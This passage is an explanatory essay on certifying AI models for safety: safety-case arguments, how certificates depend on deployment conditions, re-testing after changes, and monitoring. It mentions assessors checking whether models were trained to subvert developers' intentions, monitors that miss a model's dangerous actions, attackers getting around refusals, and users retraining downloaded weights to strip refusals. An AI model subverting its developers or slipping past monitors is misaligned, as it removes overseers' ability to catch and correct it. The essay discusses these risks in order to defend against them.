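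These are OpenAI's own accounts of its procedures, so outside checks matter. The company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors would detect any reasoning behind such subversion. The claim about training concerns how OpenAI produced the weights, while the claim about monitors concerns the model and its monitor together. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to leave confidential evidence out of its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

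### What a certificate for a model can say

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These arguments depend on the system's environment to different degrees.

| Argument | What it depends on besides the model |
|---|---|
| Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Which settings are realistic |
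| Control: other measures would stop it | The measures themselves |
| Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe, but reliably behaves as intended | The range of situations it may meet |
| Deference: a credible AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser and its independence from the model |

Inability and trustworthiness can be properties of a model's weights if the certificate specifies the class of settings it covers. For example, a developer could certify that a team of biologists with specified tools and a month of work could not get a model to help them significantly with a known weapon. The certificate would apply equally to every copy of the model. But a later team with better tools might succeed, and McDermid and colleagues question how strong any argument from inability can be while nobody fully understands the models.

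A certificate could also report how a new version compares with an old one on the same tests, or how reliably a model refuses requests that are harmful in any context. This evidence would help a hospital or a bank choose a model, but it would not show whether their finished product was safe.

Stating the conditions is the hard part. An installer can look up a cable's capacitance, but there is no similar figure for how much a set of instructions or tools adds to a language model's danger. No one has a general rule for combining models either, so an integrator can't work out a group's risk from its members' certificates, as the study by Jones and colleagues illustrates.

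A general-purpose model also has users who supply new conditions every day. A chip maker can list the voltages a pin will receive, but no one could list every document that someone might paste into a conversation. A certificate could specify "for customer service only", but that wouldn't specify what customers will ask. A developer could narrow the conditions by restricting the product itself, for instance by giving the model access to one database and no way to send messages. An integrator can check those restrictions, although they make the model less general.

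OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. They suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity measured on the weights alone would be the same in any harness, although GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores differed greatly between harnesses. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other tests, but this would help only if some of those tests ran the model with the tools and memory of the finished product. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

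### When the surroundings change

A certificate with conditions needs a rule for what happens when they change. Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive, but without any new tests the certificate would go out of date. In the impact analyses used for cars and aircraft, engineers identify the claims that a change could affect and gather new evidence only for those. A similar approach might work for an AI model.

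| Change | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | The model's own tests, then each product's tests that depended on its old behaviour |
| A customer connects the model to a new tool | What the model can do with the tool, and whether the product's controls still work |
| A company uses the model for a new purpose | The hazards of that purpose, and the requirements that follow from them |
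| Attackers find a new way around refusals | The adversarial tests and the filters |
| A product with the same weights causes an incident | Every other product that may share the fault |

The weights change only in the first case. A company that tracked only model versions would miss the other four. Attackers' methods can change without anyone at the company noticing, so someone also has to monitor the finished system in use.

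OpenAI had a similar experience before the Hugging Face incident came to light. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The old tests may have been accurate about short tasks, but they did not cover the conditions in which employees used the model.

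Monitoring is part of the environment and needs its own evidence. A monitor that works well on one model may miss dangerous actions by another, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. Monitoring also has to be fast enough for the danger involved. A weekly review of transcripts might catch a slow decline in the quality of medical advice, but it wouldn't stop an agent that can break into a company's computers in an afternoon. OpenAI's proposal to pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time is at least suited to the faster danger.

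### Why developers should still check the model

It still isn't sensible to leave safety to integrators. If a model readily explains how to make nerve gas, its developer can train it to refuse, which corrects the fault in every product that uses the new version. Otherwise thousands of companies would each have to add a filter, and some would do it badly or not at all. A small company building a homework helper may not have a chemist who could recognise the problem, while the developer can hire one. The developer can also inspect the model and its training data, which integrators often can't.

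A central fix has a drawback, because it changes a part inside many products at once. A hospital that tested its software with the old version may find that the new one refuses to answer legitimate questions about overdoses. This is why a modified component loses its acceptance letter under the FAA's rules. Developers can reduce the problem by announcing changes in advance and keeping the old version available while customers repeat their tests, unless the old version is too dangerous to leave running.

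The case for checking the model is strongest when a developer releases the weights for anyone to download. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can pause access, as OpenAI did, or quickly add a filter. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't find every copy of the old one or make anyone switch. Users can also remove the filters and retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse.

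A certificate for released weights has to cover what people could do with the model using any tools they are likely to have, including further training. It can't rely on the developer's filters, monitors or terms of use. It has to cover a much wider range of environments than a certificate for a hosted service, and some models that are safe enough to offer as a service would fail. Nobody can recall the weights, so the developer has to do this check before releasing them and allow for tools that people may invent over the following years.
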